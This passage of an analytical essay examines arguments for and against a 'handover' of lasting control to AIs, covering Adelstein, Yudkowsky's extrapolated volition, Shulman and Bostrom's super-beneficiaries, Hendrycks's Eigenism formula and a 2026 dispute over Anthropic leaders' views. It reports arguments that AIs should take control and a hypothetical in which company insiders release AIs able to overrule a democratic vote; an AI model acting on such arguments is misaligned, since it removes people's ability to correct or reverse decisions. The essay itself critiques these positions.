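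The realist can add that human rule depends on similar premises, because humans must also discover what is right and then do it. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein makes this comparison when he argues for a handover, the deliberate transfer of lasting control to AIs. AI Frontiers quotes him as saying that "philosophically reflective AIs" are "likelier to get the right answers to important moral questions" than humans.

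Adelstein is right to compare AIs with humans instead of demanding certainty, but his reason doesn't justify a handover. If AIs can discover moral truths by reasoning, they can explain that reasoning to people, who can act on it while keeping the power to correct mistakes. A handover would be risky even if, as a realist might reply, people would ignore inconvenient advice as slaveholders did. People would struggle to distinguish an AI that had found the moral truth from one that was merely good at arguing, and after a handover they could not undo a wrong choice. Since delay matters so little on a cosmic scale, a realist who cares about the distant future has reason to wait until people can tell the difference.

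In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes once making a mistake of this kind. At sixteen, he thought that creating a friendly AI required only a powerful, self-improving system that he could "wave" on its way. He later called this a "huge philosophical blunder" and looked for a way to refer moral questions back to humanity.

### What would people endorse on reflection?

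Yudkowsky did not want an AI simply to do what people asked, because their requests can rest on mistakes. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. If he knew, he would ask for box B. Reflective endorsement is the approval people would give if they knew more and had thought the matter through.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to humanity as a whole. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky accepted that they might not agree, in which case the AI should not force an answer.

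Hendrycks appeals to what people feel now when he says that, like most people, he finds the successionists' views deeply alarming. His arguments about arms races, lost values and delay carry more weight here, because they give people reasons they could still accept after long thought. But he doesn't describe how to find out what people would conclude.

His closest proposal is a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for rival moral theories and gives each theory seats according to how likely people think it is to be true. The delegates then bargain and vote. For instance, utilitarian delegates might agree not to replace humans if the Kantian delegates agreed to maximise human wellbeing. This would produce a compromise between today's theories, but it wouldn't show which of them people would still believe after further reflection.

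Hendrycks also gives a reason to distrust present opinion. If advanced AI had arrived in the 1960s, he writes, its objectives would have reflected the racist, sexist and anti-gay views that were much more common then. He thinks today's norms probably have deep flaws too, and he warns against letting AI lock them in. A successionist could reply that alarm at being replaced is one of those flaws. The alarm may equally be well founded, but we can't tell which from how many people share it.

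It is also unclear how many people think AIs should replace humans, because polls that ask this directly are hard to find. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* surveyed 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025 and found that 69% were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, including 41% who were very or extremely concerned. A quarter were not concerned at all, but that doesn't show they would welcome domination, since they may think it unlikely.

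*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of participants in a 2023 survey agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, while 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These figures total more than 100%, so some people apparently agreed with both statements. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, but the answers suggest that many people haven't settled on a view. The figures show what people expect to happen, not what they would approve of.

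Yudkowsky proposed that when people's wishes are unsettled, an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Within two days he had doubts about building this rule into the first version of the system, because it could make the programmers' early choices too hard to change.

There is good reason, though, to be slower to agree to succession. A generation that keeps control can leave the decision to a later one, but humans cannot reconsider once they have died out. The same reasoning counts against laws or institutions that would keep humans in charge forever, because they would also take the decision away from later generations.

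## Would replacement be acceptable if the AIs were happy?

Someone who would hand the future only to flourishing AIs can accept everything Hendrycks says about selfish AIs. A total utilitarian, for example, would not welcome AIs locked in endless conflict. But if AIs could be much happier and far more numerous than humans, total wellbeing might be greatest in a world without humans. Hendrycks addresses this possibility in "Suicidal Compassion", his 2026 essay in AI Frontiers.

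### The utility monster

Utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of wellbeing, regardless of species. Hendrycks calls this "species impartiality" and notes that it already leads many utilitarians to donate money to improve the lives of shrimp. If AIs could feel pleasure and pain, their wellbeing would count in the same way.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. A utilitarian would seem obliged to give the monster everything. Hendrycks argues that AIs could become real utility monsters because they might get more pleasure than humans do from each watt of power.

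In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2020) prefer the word "super-beneficiaries" and describe several ways such beings could arise. Software is quick to copy. Digital minds may also need less energy than people. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. They might think thousands of times faster than people and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. Their pleasures might also be more intense. Evolution may have made human pain stronger than human pleasure, since a few moments in a fire can end a person's chance of having children, while no single meal matters as much. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance when designing digital minds.

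Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian would give super-beneficiaries all resources and "let humanity perish" once humans were no longer useful, so Hendrycks describes the theory fairly. But they favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the AIs everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary people might find it at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. If total resources grew to a million times today's, 0.01% would be a hundred times all that humans have now.

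Hendrycks leaves out that second estimate and compares the human share to a terrarium. His argument is stronger when he asks what utilitarians would do if they could not have both. They would lose almost nothing by giving up one part in ten thousand, so their willingness to do so is poor evidence that they would protect humans if it required a larger sacrifice.

Non-utilitarians who believe in equal treatment also face this problem, because they would have to explain why humans should keep a special share. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds multiplied quickly and had an equal claim to a basic income, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live. If digital minds had equal votes, they would soon outvote humans.

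One explanation is that morality gives us reason to make people happy, but not to create happy people. On this view, never building a blissful AI wrongs no one. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version would also remove any reason to protect future generations from climate change, though a milder one could give existing people extra weight. Even the strict version would give no reason to discount the happiness of super-beneficiaries once they existed.

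### Would utilitarians risk human extinction?

Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction, but he fears that they would risk it. Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If humans died out and blissful AIs inherited the universe, the loss would be enormous in terms of hx-risk but negligible in terms of x-risk.

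Suppose a universe of happy AIs would contain a million times as much wellbeing as a future limited to humans. A utilitarian would then give up a safe human future for a gamble on the AIs if the gamble had more than a one-in-a-million chance of success.

Hendrycks imagines a democratic vote to limit AIs' power and keep humans in charge. If utilitarians at an AI company thought this would sacrifice too much future happiness, they might release AIs able to overrule the vote.

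Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with the resources available, have replied that a misaligned AI would pursue whatever goals its training happened to produce, rather than maximise anyone's wellbeing. It might fill the galaxies with machines that feel nothing. A utilitarian therefore has as much reason as anyone to make AI safe first. Delay would also lose little on a cosmic scale, which gives utilitarians another reason to wait. This answers the charge of recklessness well, but it does not cover Hendrycks's scenario, in which the utilitarians have AIs that they trust and the public stands in the way.

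Effective altruists also object that an unwelcome conclusion does not refute impartiality, since slaveholders would have found impartiality unwelcome too. Hendrycks does rely heavily on how appalling most people would find replacement. That reaction is some evidence against a theory that permits replacement, just as philosophers reject theories for permitting torture. The comparison with slavery is also imperfect, because abolition required slaveholders to give up power over others, while replacement could require people to give up their lives. But Hendrycks still needs to explain when partiality is justified, and he offers Eigenism as his explanation.

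Before that, he draws a political conclusion. He calls utilitarian influence in the AI industry a "severe insider threat" and suggests that the US government block it once AIs can do more of the research themselves. His evidence is largely professional ties. Holden Karnofsky, for example, co-founded two leading effective altruist organisations and is now a strategist at Anthropic. A career in the movement does not show that someone is a total utilitarian, let alone that they would defy a vote. The two writers he quotes as most open to AI control, Matthew Adelstein and Tom Davidson, have worked at the think tank Forethought. Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, not with democracy.

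A government that tried to remove utilitarians would have to judge employees' private philosophies, which are easy to hide. It could instead forbid anyone to release an AI capable of taking control, and put inspectors in the companies to enforce the ban. That would also stop accelerationists and people who are just careless. Hendrycks's best reason for acting, that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future, applies whatever the group believes.

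### The dispute over handover

In late November 2026 the argument turned to the intentions of Anthropic's leaders. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

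Amodei replied on X the same day. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) reproduces the opening of the post, in which he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He called government by AI a "terrible idea", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

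Those remarks do not necessarily contradict the denial. A hospital that lets an AI choose treatments can later stop, whereas a handover would remove the power to change course. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample in his *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) is a 2023 company slide, which Mills quotes as describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

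In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) replies that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Williams also writes for Hendrycks's magazine, where *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) accuses the movement of being too open to handing over the future. A chief executive has commercial reasons to deny an unpopular view, so Amodei's denial is weak evidence of what he privately thinks, though it does give the public a commitment to hold him to.

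A company could also cause a handover that its leaders sincerely oppose. Mowshowitz argues that AI companies reject handover but have no stable alternative, and that every other plan he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AIs. Lovely thinks Amodei's appeal to democracy is hollow because nobody voted on whether to build machines that replace human labour.

People who expect a handover don't necessarily want one. Williams cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. But an AI company employee quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) said that permanent human disempowerment was "not my preferred outcome", only better than everyone dying. He was resigned to AI rule and said nothing about AIs being happier than people. Teslo's percentage therefore doesn't measure how many people hold the utilitarian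 view that Hendrycks fears.

### How Eigenism works

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a theory between egoism and utilitarianism. An agent should judge an outcome by the score

S = Σ c·w

where w is a being's wellbeing, c is that being's connectedness to the agent, and Σ means adding up the results for all beings. An egoist sets c at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian gives everyone the same c. Hendrycks thinks c should vary, so that parents can care more about their own children than about strangers without ignoring strangers.

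Connectedness depends on an agent's identity pattern, the memories, relationships, values and other traits that make it what it is. Hendrycks compares this pattern to a mosaic whose tiles are pieces of information. A spouse may share many tiles with a person that no one else does, such as memories of years together, while a stranger shares only common ones, such as a language.

To divide the credit for a tile, he uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Imagine that the carriers of a tile arrive in random order. The first to arrive supplies the tile and the others add nothing new. If there are n carriers, each has a 1/n chance of arriving first, so each gets 1/n of the credit. When the tiles are independent of one another, a being's connectedness is

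c = (1/H) · Σ h/n

where h is the size of each tile the being carries, n is the number of beings that carry it, and H is the size of the whole pattern.

Hendrycks applies the same formula to communities, whose patterns include their laws, history and mutual trust. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a utility monster. Hendrycks thinks a mayor holds office on behalf of an existing community and would betray it by selling the parks, though a utilitarian might approve of the sale.

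This example, which is not from Hendrycks's paper, shows how the formula can count against replacement. Suppose a community's pattern contains 10 bits of information, 8 specific to that community and 2 generic. One hundred humans carry all 10 bits, and each has a wellbeing of 10. Each human's connectedness is 1/100, so S = 100 × 1/100 × 10 = 10.

If we add 9,900 AIs that each have a wellbeing of 1 and carry only the generic bits, total wellbeing rises from 1,000 to 10,900, so a total utilitarian would approve. But 10,000 beings now share the generic bits. The humans keep all the credit for the 8 particular bits and 1% of the credit for the other 2, so their combined connectedness is 0.802 and the AIs' is 0.198. S is then 0.802 × 10 + 0.198 × 1, or about 8.2, which is lower than before.

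If the AIs replaced the humans, the particular bits would be lost and S would fall to 0.2, even though total wellbeing would be 9,900. Building more such AIs would not raise S, because the same credit would only be split among more of them.

### Objections to the formula

Adelstein, whom Hendrycks had criticised, replies in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* that this way of sharing credit leads to absurd results. Suppose the 100 humans are miserable, with a wellbeing of −10, so S is −10. Adding 9,900 AIs with a wellbeing of −1 raises S to about −8.2. Under the formula, this is an improvement, although it creates 9,900 miserable beings and helps no one.

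Hendrycks could avoid this by no longer dividing credit among carriers, since he says the penalty for redundancy is not essential to Eigenism. Each human would then have a connectedness of 1 and each AI 0.2, and adding miserable AIs would make S worse, as it should. But in the original example the humans would score 1,000 and the AIs that replaced them 9,900 × 0.2 × 1, or 1,980, so the change that answers Adelstein would bring back the case for replacement. Hendrycks might divide the credit for happiness but not for suffering, though he would need to explain why.

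Adelstein also objects to the weights. Hendrycks estimates a typical person's connectedness to themselves at 0.577 and to a foreign stranger at 6.3 × 10⁻¹³, a ratio of more than 900 billion (Adelstein gives 360 billion). By the same estimates, a person's connectedness to a family dog is more than three quarters of their connectedness to all 7.8 billion foreign strangers combined. Hendrycks calls the numbers illustrative and adds that people have further reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone benefits from norms against cruelty. But the theory was supposed to match common sense, and few people would rank a pet so close to most of humanity.

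The formula also gives less protection against utility monsters than Hendrycks suggests. His proof in the appendix concerns newcomers who are barely happy. Sharing credit limits the influence of their numbers, but nothing limits their wellbeing, w. In the example, AIs that carried only the generic bits would outscore the humans they replaced if their wellbeing were above 50, because 0.2 × 50 = 10, the humans' score. If generic bits made up 1% of the pattern, the AIs would need to be more than 100 times as happy as humans. Hendrycks's imaginary supercomputer would pass that threshold, since it feels pleasures thousands of times more intense. He says the supercomputer has no connection to Chicago, which would make its score zero. But an AI trained on human writing would share at least a language with the city, and his table gives even chickens some connectedness.

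AIs that were not strangers would need much less wellbeing. Suppose 100 AIs carried all 10 bits and had a wellbeing of 20. S would be 15 if they lived alongside the humans and 20 if they replaced them. So the formula counts against replacement by strangers unless they are happy enough, but it can favour replacement by AIs that have absorbed the community's culture and memories. Shulman and Bostrom noticed a similar problem in 2020. They wrote that favouring members of our communities would not exclude AIs that had joined them, and that people might have closer ties to such AIs than to humans on the other side of the world. Hendrycks's estimates support this point, since he gives a close AI companion, if it is sentient, more than three times the connectedness of a best friend.

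Hendrycks explicitly rejects replacing living people with simulations. He says a living being is the densest carrier of its own pattern, and he wants future communities to reconstruct people only when ordinary survival fails. He hopes that AIs with close human companions would defend those companions as part of themselves. These are good reasons to doubt that AIs could soon carry everything that humans carry. But he also holds that a pattern does not depend entirely on the body or machine that contains it. So if AIs did carry it all, humans would have no further claim to stay under his formula.

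He offers a variant that seems to give irreplaceable people an absolute right to life. It replaces wellbeing (w) with its natural logarithm, which falls without limit as w approaches zero, the value he assigns to death. But when he extends the variant to cover suffering, he uses ln(w + 1), which is 0 at death, so the absolute protection disappears. Even the first version would not protect humans whose whole pattern AIs also carried, because those humans would no longer be irreplaceable.

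### From a warning about lock-in to a defence of human control

In 2023 Hendrycks warned against using AI to lock in present values. In 2026 he put "lock-in" in quotation marks and treated it as the utilitarians' name for humans keeping control of the long-term future. The two positions are compatible, since people can stay in control and still change their values.

Eigenism makes moral change harder to justify, however, because the value it assigns to a future depends on how much of the existing pattern survives. Suppose 2 of the community's 8 particular bits are segregation laws. If the humans repeal them without replacing them, 8 of the original 10 bits remain, and S falls from 10 to 8 unless wellbeing improves. Hendrycks accepts that a large enough gain in wellbeing can justify losing part of a pattern. Here average wellbeing would have to rise above 12.5. If only ten people suffered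 under the laws and no one else gained from repeal, each of the ten would have to gain more than 25 units, two and a half times the average member's total wellbeing.
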